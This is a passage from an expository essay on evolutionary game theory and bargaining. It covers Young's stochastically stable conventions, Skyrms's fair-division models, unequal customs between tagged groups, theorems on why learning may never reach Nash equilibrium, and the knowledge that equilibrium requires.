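This matters for the proof because a convention that is hard to leave could also be hard to reach. In the example, the easiest exits lead upwards from every split below 0.7 and downwards from every split above it, so the populations can reach 0.7 from anywhere by taking the easiest exit each time. Reaching any other split would require at least one harder move.

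### What gives one side a larger share

The formula gives an unusual account of bargaining power, in which a side does well in the long run if it takes many mistakes to make its members concede. The reason it takes many doesn't matter, and some of the possible reasons are hard to guess in advance.

Information affects how the surplus is divided. If As look at 20 past demands and Bs at only 10, the same fraction of a sample represents twice as many mistakes for an A. If A's share is x and both sides value money equally, A concedes d after about 20d/x mistakes and B after about 10d/(1 − x). These are equal when A gets two thirds. In general, the sample sizes become weights in the Nash product. The better-informed side gets more because a few odd demands have less effect on people who have seen many ordinary ones, not because its members use their information to outwit anyone.

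Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, found a case in which an apparent advantage leaves its holders worse off. In this model, when two demands leave part of the surplus unclaimed, each side also gets a fixed fraction of the remainder. Suppose that As always get half of it and Bs none, and that the sides are otherwise alike. An A who asks for one step less, and meets a B who makes the usual demand, recovers half the step. An A therefore loses half as much by conceding as it would without a share of the remainder, so half as many mistakes are enough to make As concede, and the stable split gives A only a third. The As end up with the worse convention because they get part of the remainder and the Bs do not. Somebody with foresight might have declined the extra half step, but nobody in the population has any reason to connect it with the worse convention.

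Outside options can reduce their holder's share in a similar way. In Sawa's version of the model, each party must give up a fixed alternative to bargain, so a failed deal feels like the loss of that alternative. People who dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size concede early to avoid that loss. In one numerical case, a party that gave up an option worth 10% of the surplus ended with about 42%, against 58% for a party that had no option. An option worth half the surplus raised the first party's share to about 60%, because people also resist concessions strongly when their share is close to what they gave up.

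The result is more fragile when the pattern of mistakes varies. Young's conclusion still holds if one side makes mistakes twice as often as the other, because a constant factor is negligible next to the difference between, say, five mistakes and two. But it changes if one side's mistakes are rarer by an order of magnitude, as when As err with probability ε and Bs with probability ε². Each mistake by a B then counts as two, so an A becomes twice as hard to dislodge. For parties who value money equally, the stable split moves from one half to two thirds in favour of A, the more careless side. Sawa cites James Bergin and Barton Lipman's general warning that the selected outcome is sensitive to how the theorist specifies the mistakes. In the contract game, for instance, random mistakes lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and purposeful ones to Nash's, according to *Conventional contracts,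 intentional behavior and logit choice*.

A small amount of reasoning need not change how the surplus is divided. Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, introduced people who work out the other side's best reply and reply to that. This is sometimes an advantage, but if everyone is equally well informed about the past, the Nash solution is still the only long-run outcome.

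### When the two sides mix

Young also allowed the members of a population to differ. Over a long enough time, random pairing will give a run of unusual demands to the members who give way most easily, so these members determine how secure a convention is. If the same kinds of people appear on both sides, as when those who buy today sell tomorrow, the weakest member on each side is the same sort of person. In a population containing both of the utility functions in the earlier example, the risk-averse members on each side give way first, A's at a fraction of about d/(2x) and B's at about d/(2(1 − x)). These fractions are equal only when x is one half.

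Fifty-fifty is thus the only stable split whenever people sometimes change sides, however varied they are. This may be the most useful of Young's results for explaining actual customs, because it is often easy to find out whether people change roles, while applying the Nash solution to landlords and tenants would require measuring utilities that nobody observes. The result also explains an even split without assuming that anybody wants to be fair.

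### More parties and earlier investments

Agastya (1994), in *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, extended the process to three or more parties, each of whom supplies an input to production and names a wage for it. Because some of them might produce without the others, the result depends on the core, which is the set of divisions in which no subgroup gets less than it could produce alone. If the gain from cooperation increases with the size of the group, the conventions are exactly the divisions in the core, and people who only sample past demands reach one of them. With rare mistakes, the process favours the division in the core with the highest product of utilities. Suppose that three parties can produce 120 together, that the first two could produce 90 without the third, and that no other pair can produce anything. An equal division would give the first two 80 between them, less than the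 90 they could produce alone. The division in the core with the highest product is 45, 45 and 30. Agastya had to assume that people make only small mistakes, because cycles among several parties otherwise make the analysis very difficult.

Prior investment is a more serious problem for the Nash solution. A supplier may have to build a special machine before bargaining over the price of its output, and the buyer can then demand a share of the gain without having paid for the machine. Tore Ellingsen and Jack Robles studied this "hold-up problem" in 2000 and found that the bargaining procedure determines whether experience solves it. If the parties play the demand game after the investment, any level of investment is consistent with rational play, but only efficient outcomes are evolutionarily stable. If the buyer instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, rational play leads to the minimum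 investment, but any level can be evolutionarily stable.

The favorable result for suppliers does not hold when the parties' options change. In *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining* (Robles 2023), a party can leave and find a new partner but loses its investment by doing so. The more the investment cost, the smaller the investor's share of the gross surplus under the stable convention, and people invest too little.

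### Fair division in a single population

Young's even split requires mistakes and a very long time. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms asked how often people would reach an even split without either. He used a single population in which everybody meets everybody and nobody has a role such as landlord or tenant. The share of people making each demand changed according to the replicator dynamics.

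Suppose people can demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a cake. If everyone demands half, a newcomer who demands 1/3 gets 1/3 and one who demands 2/3 gets nothing, so equal division is stable. Neither of the other demands is stable when everyone makes it. If everyone demands 1/3, a newcomer can get more by demanding more, and if everyone demands 2/3, they all get nothing.

A mixed population can also be stable. Suppose half the population is modest and demands 1/3, while the other half is greedy and demands 2/3. The modest always get 1/3. The greedy get 2/3 only when they meet a modest person, which happens half the time, so they also average 1/3. If the greedy become more common, they meet each other more often and their average falls. If they become rarer, their average rises, so the population returns to an even split. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against the modest and averages 1/2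 × 1/2 = 1/4, less than everyone else. Demanding half therefore cannot spread from a few newcomers, even though everyone would get 1/2 if the whole population did it.

The mixture wastes a third of the cake. In a quarter of all meetings, both people are greedy and get nothing, and in another quarter both are modest and leave a third of the cake unclaimed. More generally, if people demand either x or 1 − x, with x below one half, the mixture settles when a fraction x/(1 − x) of the population is modest. Everybody then earns x on average, and the population wastes 1 − 2x of the cake. Demands of 40% and 60% give the same proportions as the wasteful equilibrium described earlier for two populations.

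However, a small disturbance would push those two populations away from that equilibrium, as it would at the mixed equilibrium of the contract example. They would keep moving until all the landlords were greedy and all the tenants modest, or the other way round. A single population cannot separate in this way because its members cannot tell who should be greedy and who modest.

Skyrms started computer simulations from random proportions of people who demanded anywhere from none to all of ten slices. About 62% of the runs ended in equal division. Most of the others ended in a mixture of people who demanded four slices and people who demanded six. Equal division is by far the most likely result, but a process that fails to produce it more than a third of the time is a weak explanation for a norm that seems nearly universal.

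### Meeting people like oneself

Skyrms's remedy was to drop the assumption that people meet purely at random. Suppose that a fraction e of each person's meetings are with people of the same type and that the rest are random. The modest still earn 1/3. The greedy now meet each other more often, so they become rarer, until half their meetings are with modest people and they again earn 1/3. A fair-minded newcomer also meets modest people half the time and meets other fair-minded people in a fraction e of meetings, so the newcomer earns ½(½ + e), which exceeds 1/3 when e is more than 1/6. A fairly weak tendency for like to meet like is therefore enough to destroy the mixture of 1/3 and 2/3, and Skyrms also found in simulations that a small amount of correlation has a large effect.

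J. McKenzie Alexander and Skyrms found a natural source of such correlation in *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999). In their model, people on a grid bargained only with their neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99% of runs, usually quickly. Fair-minded people in a block earn one half in every meeting with each other. Greedy people on the edge of the block can do well for a while if they have modest neighbours to exploit, but those neighbours then copy them, and greedy people earn nothing from each other. The same clusters would form if children resembled their parents and stayed nearby, or if people imitated only those they could see.

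Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny objected in 1998, in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, that Skyrms had chosen the convenient kind of correlation. Greedy people have good reason to avoid each other and look for modest partners. If they succeed, the correlation favours the unequal mixture instead. In the same example, if greedy people replace a fifth of their meetings with each other by meetings with modest people, the mixture settles with only 37.5% of the population modest, and a fair-minded newcomer who meets people at random earns 0.19 instead of 0.25. If both kinds of correlation are possible, the model explains fair division only to the extent that somebody can show which kind actually occurred.

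The neighbour model partly resolves this objection. People who live near others like themselves do not need to recognise anyone, whereas a greedy person can avoid other greedy people only by identifying them before the bargaining starts. The correlation that favours equal division therefore requires people to know less, which is an advantage in an account meant to work without foresight. But human beings have reputations, and a known bully may well prefer timid company. The model therefore shows that the favourable correlation arises more easily in populations with little information, but not that it is the stronger of the two in a human society.

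Random experiments may also help a population escape the unequal mixture. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 people who met at random, copied successful demands and, 1% of the time, switched to a random strategy. When two people's demands left something over, they shared the whole surplus in proportion to those demands. Nearly everyone soon demanded half, consistently across different rules for copying. Mixtures of modest and greedy people can resist a few newcomers under these payoffs too, so the improvement on Skyrms's 62% probably comes from constant random changes in a small population.

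Dawid and Dermietzel then added a responsive strategy. A responsive person recognises what the opponent is committed to demanding and asks for exactly the rest, which avoids disagreement, and two responsive people split evenly. Ellingsen had concluded in an earlier mathematical analysis that equal division was the only stable outcome once responsive people were present, but in the simulations, adding them led to repeated episodes in which demands strayed far from one half and many deals failed.

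A calculation suggests why the equal split can break down. When everyone is either fair-minded or responsive, everyone earns exactly one half, so copying doesn't keep the proportions steady, and random changes can increase the share of responsive people. A newcomer who demands nearly everything gets it from responsive people and gets nothing from fair-minded ones. Once more than half the population is responsive, the newcomer earns more than one half on average. Others then imitate the newcomer, and their demands conflict when they meet. Ellingsen's stable states also required more than half the population to be stubbornly fair. In this model, the equal split is at risk when too many people adapt to their opponents instead of always demanding half.

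### Groups that people can tell apart

Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young showed how easily equal division can fail in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001). In their simulations, people demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a surplus. Each remembers a limited number of past opponents and usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against them. When everyone looks alike, the population tends to reach equal division, but it can spend a long time with people demanding either 30% or 70% and many deals failing.

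The authors then gave each person one of two visible tags, such as a colour. The tag has no effect on abilities or payoffs, but people keep separate memories of how each colour has behaved. By chance, members of one colour may meet several opponents of the other colour who make low demands. They then demand more the next time they meet that colour, whose members learn to demand less, and a custom develops in which the first colour takes 70% and the other 30%. Members of the favoured colour may still split evenly among themselves. Nobody in the model starts out prejudiced, since each person only infers, correctly, which demand will bring the highest payoff.

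Tags make this possible by splitting one population into two groups, so that people can tell from the tag who should be greedy. This removes both the waste and the equality. In Skyrms's numbers, everyone in the untagged mixture of demands for 1/3 and 2/3 earned 1/3 on average. When the two groups meet under an unequal custom, the disadvantaged group still earns 1/3 and the favoured group now earns 2/3. The disadvantaged group does no worse than in the untagged mixture, which may be one reason that such arrangements can look acceptable from the inside, but it earns a third less than it would under an even split.

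Young's method still favours the even split between groups that are otherwise alike. Under the unequal custom, favoured people lower their demand from 70 to 50 once 2/7 of their sample (about 29%) has demanded 50. Under the even custom, people lower their demand from 50 to 30 only when 40% of their sample has demanded 70. With samples of 20, it therefore takes six mistakes to end the unequal custom and eight to end the even one. But if each mistake has a 1 in 100 chance, six will rarely coincide, and the wait becomes much longer as people remember more. In practice the unequal custom might last a very long time, even though it is not stochastically stable.

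In later work, inequality has tended to look more durable. The physicist Gérard Weisbuch rebuilt the tagged model in *Persistence of Discrimination* (2018). In his version, people keep a running estimate of what each demand yields and choose the better demands more often, but not always the best one. Small initial biases between the groups grew and then lasted.

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor developed the subject furthest, in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). In her models, populations learn by imitation or from their own experience, and unequal customs between groups emerge regularly even when the groups differ only in their tag. A difference in size alone can decide which group loses. If 90% of a population belongs to one group and people meet at random, members of the minority meet the majority in 90% of their encounters, while members of the majority meet the minority in only 10%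 of theirs. The minority therefore learns about the majority roughly nine times as fast as the majority learns about the minority.

Suppose the possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, and each is equally common at the start. A demand of 40 always succeeds and earns 40. A demand of 50 succeeds two times in three and earns 33 on average, and a demand of 60 succeeds one time in three and earns 20 on average. The minority quickly learns to ask for 40. The majority learns more slowly, and by the time it adjusts, its best response to a group that asks for 40 is to demand 60. O'Connor calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar result in biology in which the slower-evolving of two species gains more from an exchange. The same mechanism appeared in the contract example, where the side that adapted faster gave way.

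The effect can also run in reverse. If 80% of the majority start out demanding 40 and the rest demand 60, a minority member earns 48 by demanding 60, and only 40 by demanding either 40 or 50. The minority learns faster, so its members come to demand 60 and the majority has to adjust to them. Whether fast learning helps or hurts a group therefore depends on whether the other side's initial demands are mostly low or mostly high.

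## The case that adjustment need not settle anywhere

Nash's argument applies only once the share of people taking each action has stopped changing. Sceptics think that people who look only at their own payoffs and at what others have done may keep adjusting for ever. If they are right, the usual defence of equilibrium, that "the players will eventually get there", is false for games in general. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note that theorists have searched for more than seventy years without finding a practical rule that always reaches equilibrium, and suggest that game theory should start from wherever learning leads instead.

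The sceptics have strong theorems. It is less clear that these count against learned bargains, because they rely on features that bargains may lack.

### Shapley's cycle

Fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the other's average past behaviour, was the first rule shown not to settle in some games. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1963), a memorandum for the research institute RAND that became an article in 1964, described a game in which it never settles. In a simple version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player gets a payoff of 1 for matching the column player. The column player gets a payoff of 1 for picking the next number up from the row player's, with 1 following 3.

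| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average. Suppose that both start with 1, and that a player who finds two numbers equally good keeps to the current one. Play then goes as follows:

| Rounds | Row picks | Column picks | Who gets 1 |
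|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | Column |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | Row |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | Column |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | Row |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | Column |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| 75–118 | 1 | 2 | Column |

After round 1, the column player has seen only a 1 and so picks 2. The row player keeps picking 1 until the column player has picked 2 more often than 1, which happens in round 3, and then switches to 2. Each switch leads the other player to switch too, once the new number has been picked more often than the old one. This takes longer as the record of past picks grows, and eventually each run of identical rounds is about 47% longer than the one before.

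The averages do not settle either. The share of each number in a player's record keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. But the players do better than at the equilibrium, because together they earn 1 in every round instead of an average of 2/3.

Populations of imitators can go through the same six-step cycle as players who keep records. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that a cycle is stable under fictitious play if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamics, and found a fast way to test whether a given cycle is stable.

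People also seem to cycle, though this does less damage to Nash's interpretation. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two games in which each player had three actions. In theory, learning should reach equilibrium in one game but not the other. The data contained strong cycles, yet average play was close to equilibrium in every version. This supports Nash's conclusion about average behaviour better than his assumption that the frequencies are stable.

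### When nobody knows what the others want

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that every uncoupled adjustment rule, like fictitious play, fails to reach equilibrium in some games. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment can depend on their own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Imitation, reinforcement and best replies to past play are all uncoupled, so the result covers most of what people mean by adjustment without foresight.

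Let x be the current mixed strategies of all the players, and uᵢ player i's payoff function. In general, a rule of adjustment gives the rate of change of player i's strategy as

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; u₁, …, uₙ).

Under an uncoupled rule, Fᵢ(x; uᵢ), player i's adjustment depends on the current state of play x and on that player's own payoff function uᵢ, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell considered families of games with exactly one equilibrium each, so that players need not choose among several. They called a rule Nash-convergent for a family if it leads to equilibrium from every starting point in every game in the family. They also required the rule to be smooth and small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially. They proved that, for some games, no such uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for the family of all games with nearly the same payoffs.

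One of their two proofs uses a game by the economist James Jordan. Three players each choose left or right. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1, and each gets 1 for succeeding. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses left half the time. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that player 1 drifts to choosing left 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%.
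2. Raise one of player 3's payoffs for success from 1 to about 1.04. Player 3 is now indifferent between left and right when player 1 chooses left 51% of the time, so the new state is the equilibrium of the altered game. A Nash-convergent rule must leave player 1 there.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 in the same way in both. In the original game, player 1 therefore does not move back to 50% either. By the same argument, neither of the others corrects a drift of their own.
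4. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, which means that its eigenvalues add up to zero. If small deviations died out, every eigenvalue would have a negative real part and the sum would be negative.

A player who knows their own payoffs and what everyone else is doing has enough information to stay at an equilibrium, but the theorem shows that this information may not be enough to reach one.

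The theorem has exceptions in special families of games, including two-person games of pure conflict and two-person potential games. Some uncoupled rules converge in these games because a player can infer something about the other's payoffs from their own. The theorem also covers only rules that respond to the current state and involve no chance. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, allows random experiments and some memory. If a game has a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody mixes, players who recall only the last two rounds can then be sure of eventually reaching one. The demand game and the contract game both have pure equilibria.

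### When the players know everything

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that some games have no adjustment rule that meets the following conditions, even if the rule can use everyone's payoffs. The rule must be continuous and deterministic, and every equilibrium must be a resting point. There must also be a continuous function of the current state, measuring the distance still to go, that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is constant across any connected set of equilibria.

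The proof uses a game from a 1986 article by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in which each player has three actions. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. If a suitable rule existed, the flow of play would carry every state towards the loop and so squeeze the whole space of strategies into a thin tube around it. But the tube has a hole through the middle, which the space of strategies lacks, and the flow cannot create one because it is continuous. For a similar reason, one cannot shrink a disc onto its rim without tearing it.

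The loop exists only because of numerical coincidences among the payoffs. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points. For those games, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that always works, which is to choose one equilibrium and have every player move straight towards it. This rule is useless as an account of learning, because somebody must find the equilibrium first.

They also extended the theorem to approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. This version survives small changes to the payoffs, so it does not depend on a coincidence in their values. An earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), put the tolerance at up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. However, the extension requires every approximate equilibrium to be a resting point, which is a strong requirement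 because people there may still be able to gain a little by switching.

The 2023 theorem probably matters less to the mass-action reading than Hart and Mas-Colell's. Its greater generality adds little here because nobody supposes that whole populations know one another's payoffs. Biggar and colleagues also point out that convergent rules exist even in the Kohlberg–Mertens game if V may take different values at different points of the loop. And the theorem does not apply to rules that involve chance, which most models of learned bargaining use.

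### How long any process must take

A rule that reaches equilibrium in principle may still take too long. In the 2000s, computer scientists proved that finding an equilibrium is "PPAD-complete", even with two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for solving them, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

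If a learning process with easily computed steps always took people to an equilibrium in few steps, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating the people. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. If they are right, every such process must be extremely slow in some large games. The same holds for processes that reach only a reasonably close approximation to equilibrium. It also holds for markets and populations, since a computer could simulate those too.

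Biggar and colleagues asked whether learning could succeed given unlimited time if each step is easy to calculate. They conjectured that no such rule works in every game unless all PPAD problems have fast solutions. They proved this for the rule of moving straight towards an equilibrium. Each step gives a direction, and a computer can quickly check whether an equilibrium lies on the line in that direction, so calculating the step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They also proved that an easy rule cannot have an easily calculated measure of progress, like the quantity P in the contract example, unless two classes of problems that experts think are different are in fact the same. The full conjecture is open, and they argue that the standard method of proof is unlikely to settle it.

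Learning can be slow even in games whose equilibria are easy to find. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan studied fictitious play in games of pure conflict, where it always converges. They found that if each player has n actions and ties are broken unfavourably, the error may shrink only in proportion to t^(−1/n), where t is the number of rounds. With ten actions, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

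### Where learning does end up

Recent work tries to describe directly where learning ends up. It uses a graph with a point for each pair of actions and an arrow from one pair to another if a single player can make the change and gain by it. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of pairs in which the arrows lead from any pair to any other but never out of the group. Shapley's game has one, the six-pair cycle. The contract example has two, a–α and b–β, each a single pair.

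Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium. An attractor is a smallest set of states that draws in everything starting near it. They conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria match one to one, which would have made it easy to calculate where populations can end up. But Biggar and Papadimitriou found counterexamples in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025). In one two-player game, populations can escape from one sink equilibrium and reach another, so the game has two sink equilibria but only one attractor. They also found an easily checked condition that rules out such escapes in two-player games. Shapley's cycle meets it when the gains at each step are equal, as in the version above. In 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou showed that a sink equilibrium that is a simple cycle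 is always an attractor, whatever the size of the gains.

Milionis and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and J. Doyne Farmer found that cycles of best replies predicted when six learning rules would fail to converge.

### Learning without regret

The *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974, is weaker than Nash equilibrium and much easier to learn. In it, a hypothetical mediator draws a combination of actions at random, with known probabilities, and tells each player only their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case in which one player's advice carries no information about another's.

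For instance, the parties in the contract example could toss a coin and sign a–α on heads and b–β on tails. Neither gains by naming a different contract, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with −1/4 at the mixed equilibrium. Mailath mentions a similar coin toss to settle the wage negotiation.

In Shapley's game, suppose the mediator draws one of the six pairs in the cycle, all equally likely. A row player told to pick 1 knows the column player is equally likely to have been told 1 or 2. Picking 1 or 2 earns 1/2 on average, and picking 3 earns nothing, so the row player has no reason to disobey. The same is true of every other instruction to either player. Both players expect 1/2, more than the 1/3 they get at the Nash equilibrium.

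Players can reach correlated equilibria without a mediator. In the method that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, each player calculates after every round how much more they would have earned by choosing another action, k, every time they chose their current one. If the amount is positive, it is the player's regret, and the player switches to k with a probability proportional to it. When everyone does this, the frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. The rule is uncoupled, and it succeeds because the players all respond to the same history, which takes the place of the mediator.

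This guarantee covers only averages over time, so day-to-day behaviour can keep changing. Many simpler regret-based rules reach only a weaker "coarse" correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing the advice. Milionis and colleagues cite cases in which play under such rules is cyclic or even chaotic, although the averages behave well. Regret-based learning also leaves the terms of a bargain even less determined than Nash equilibrium does, because any lottery over acceptable contracts is a correlated equilibrium of the contract game.

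### Searching at random

Dean Foster and Young found a way for players to get close to Nash equilibrium itself. In their model of hypothesis testing, each player holds a theory of how the opponent behaves, such as "left 40% of the time", and chooses a nearly best reply to it. Occasionally, the player tests the theory against a long series of the opponent's choices. If the theory fits badly, the player discards it and picks a new one at random.

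Near an equilibrium, the players' theories are roughly right, so the players seldom reject them. Elsewhere at least one theory is wrong, so eventually a player rejects it and the search resumes. The players are therefore close to equilibrium most of the time, but they never settle there for good, because an unlucky series of choices will occasionally make a player reject a correct theory. Since play never settles, the method does not contradict the theorem on uncoupled rules, as Hart and Mas-Colell note.

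The method depends on luck, and its chance of success falls quickly as the number of actions grows. Suppose that the players in Shapley's game draw their theories uniformly at random from all possible mixtures. The chance that both draw theories within five percentage points of 1/3 for every number is about 1 in 4,400, and each attempt requires a long test. Random search shows that people who know nothing about each other's payoffs can reach equilibrium, but it is not a plausible account of how they would do so in a complicated game.

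### Small populations

A small population that reaches an equilibrium may be unable to stay there. Axel Bernergård and Karl Wärneryd, in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, trace the problem to the fact that people never meet themselves. Suppose people meet in random pairs, and both members of a pair get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In an infinite population, an even split between two actions is an equilibrium. In a population of ten, though, each person faces four others who make the same choice and five who make the opposite one. Staying put earns 4/9 on average and switching earns 5/9, so everyone wants to switch. There is some gain from switching in any finite population, however large.

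In symmetric games with two actions, a mixed equilibrium has a counterpart in a finite population exactly when each action is a best reply to the other. Skyrms's mixture of modest people, who demand 1/3 of the cake, and greedy people, who demand 2/3, meets this condition. In a population with five of each, a modest person earns 1/3 and would earn 8/27, or about 0.30, by becoming greedy. A greedy person earns 10/27, or about 0.37, and would earn 1/3 by becoming modest. The wasteful mixture is therefore slightly more secure in a small population than in an infinite one, where nobody loses by switching between the two demands.

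With three actions, the link with evolutionary stability no longer holds. If nine people play rock, paper, scissors, with three choosing each action, they are not at an equilibrium. Someone who plays rock faces three papers but only two other rocks, and would do better with scissors. Yet equal shares are stable in an infinite population, in the weak sense that no small group of newcomers does better.

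The problem disappears when the two sides come from separate populations, because a landlord's own choice doesn't affect the mix of tenants. Some mixtures are still impossible for the more trivial reason that a population may not divide into the required fractions. For example, ten column players cannot divide so that exactly 3/8 of them choose α.

### Why simple bargains escape the worst cases

In Shapley's game, no pair of choices suits both players. Whenever one gets 1, the other gets nothing and has a reason to switch. In the contract game, by contrast, an agreement pays both players, and neither can gain by naming something else.

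Best replies also lead to agreement from any starting point. If a landlord and a tenant name different contracts, either can switch to the other's contract, and they agree. If the landlord asks for 70 out of 100 and the tenant asks for 60, the landlord's best reply is to ask for 40, and the tenant then has no reason to change. The same is true for any pair of demands, provided that neither side demands everything. Game theorists call such games weakly acyclic, and Biggar and Papadimitriou note that their only sink equilibria are pure Nash equilibria. Computational hardness doesn't matter either, since it is an equilibrium of the contract game for both sides to name the first contract on the list, however many contracts there are.

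Even if a path exists, some learning rules may not follow it. Suppose the landlord and the tenant named different contracts yesterday, and each now accepts what the other asked for. If they swap positions like this every day, they will never agree. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, showed that fictitious play can also fail in certain coordination games. They found that players do learn to coordinate if they eventually forget the past and sometimes act at random. Young's bargaining model includes both features, and its random samples ensure that at some point one side will keep its proposal while the other accepts it.

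This protection can disappear when the bargain is part of a larger game. Suppose any two of three parties can share 120 and leave the third with nothing. If A and B take 60 each, C can offer B 70 and keep 50. A, now left out, can offer C 60, and then B has a reason to outbid A. Whichever pair shares the money, the excluded party can offer one of them more, so no division lasts. Agastya's multi-party model avoids this only because it assumes the gain from cooperation increases with the size of the group.

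Enforcement can also produce a cycle between two parties. Under a lease that gives the landlord a share of the harvest, the tenant may hide some of the crop and the landlord may pay for an inspection. When tenants are honest, landlords stop inspecting to save money. Tenants then start hiding grain, landlords start inspecting again, and tenants return to honesty. The share written in the lease may be a stable convention even while behaviour under it keeps cycling.

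Whether the averages settle can depend on the length of the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou explain that if fictitious play in a two-player game follows a stable cycle of four steps like this one, the long-run averages still converge to a Nash equilibrium. Landlords and tenants can therefore learn what the lease is worth to them. The averages do not converge on longer cycles such as Shapley's when the equilibrium mixes all the actions. If there were several ways to cheat and several ways to inspect, the apparent value of a lease could keep rising and falling over longer and longer periods. A side that compared it with another lease during a bad run might then abandon terms that had suited both.

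## The case that bargainers must reason about each other

A landlord who predicts how a tenant will respond can avoid the cycle of cheating and inspection by inspecting at a steady rate, just often enough to make hiding grain unprofitable. Many theorists think that bargaining in general depends on such predictions, because each side's best demand depends on what the other will demand, which in turn depends on what the other expects. Some theorists derive accurate expectations from rationality and others from a shared culture, while a few doubt that people in a new situation will have them at all.

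### Deducing the other side's demand

In the seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues, van Damme restated the rationalistic reading, in which players deduce the equilibrium before they act. This reading requires that players randomise when the solution calls for it, that they know both the game and its solution, and that there is only one solution. The assumption of a single solution is much harder to drop than the one about randomising, which theorists can do without because John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a player's mixed strategy can represent what the other players believe about that player.

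The demand game has an equilibrium for every way of splitting the 100. A landlord who knows the tenant is rational can conclude that the tenant will ask for whatever the tenant expects the landlord to leave. To work out that amount, the landlord must know what the tenant expects the landlord to demand, so the reasoning is circular. If the landlord settles on 60–40 and the tenant on 50–50, their demands total 110 and they get nothing, although each acted on an equilibrium.

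One can restore uniqueness by specifying the negotiation in more detail. Van Damme described a version of the alternating-offers model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1982. The parties take turns to propose a division, and after each rejection there is a small probability p that the talks break down for good. Assume also that nobody makes a threat they would not carry out. Each proposer then offers just enough to make the other party indifferent between accepting and risking a breakdown in order to make a counter-offer. If both value money equally and the proposer keeps a share x, then

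1 − x = (1 − p)x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

With a 10% chance of breakdown, the first proposer gets about 53%. As that chance shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution. This solution gives 2/3 to a party that values every unit equally and 1/3 to one with the square-root utility used earlier. Young's populations reach the same division through rare mistakes.

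Rubinstein's bargainers reach agreement through foresight. They agree on the first offer, but only because each knows the other's utilities and has worked out how the other would respond to offers that neither will ever make. The result also depends on their taking turns, because if they named their demands simultaneously, many other divisions would be equilibria too.

### What two bargainers must know

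Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much knowledge is enough for a Nash equilibrium between two players. They define a player's conjecture as the probabilities that player assigns to the other's actions, and they count a player as knowing something if the player assigns it probability 1. If each player knows both payoff functions, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

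The proof is short. Suppose the tenant thinks the landlord might demand 60. The tenant knows that the landlord is rational and knows the landlord's payoffs and conjecture, so 60 must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same is true of every other demand either considers possible. Both conjectures therefore give weight only to best replies, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, had thought that equilibrium required common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. But with two players, the landlord need not know that the tenant knows the landlord's conjecture. With three or more, the conjectures do have to be common knowledge, and the players' beliefs may differ only because their information differs.

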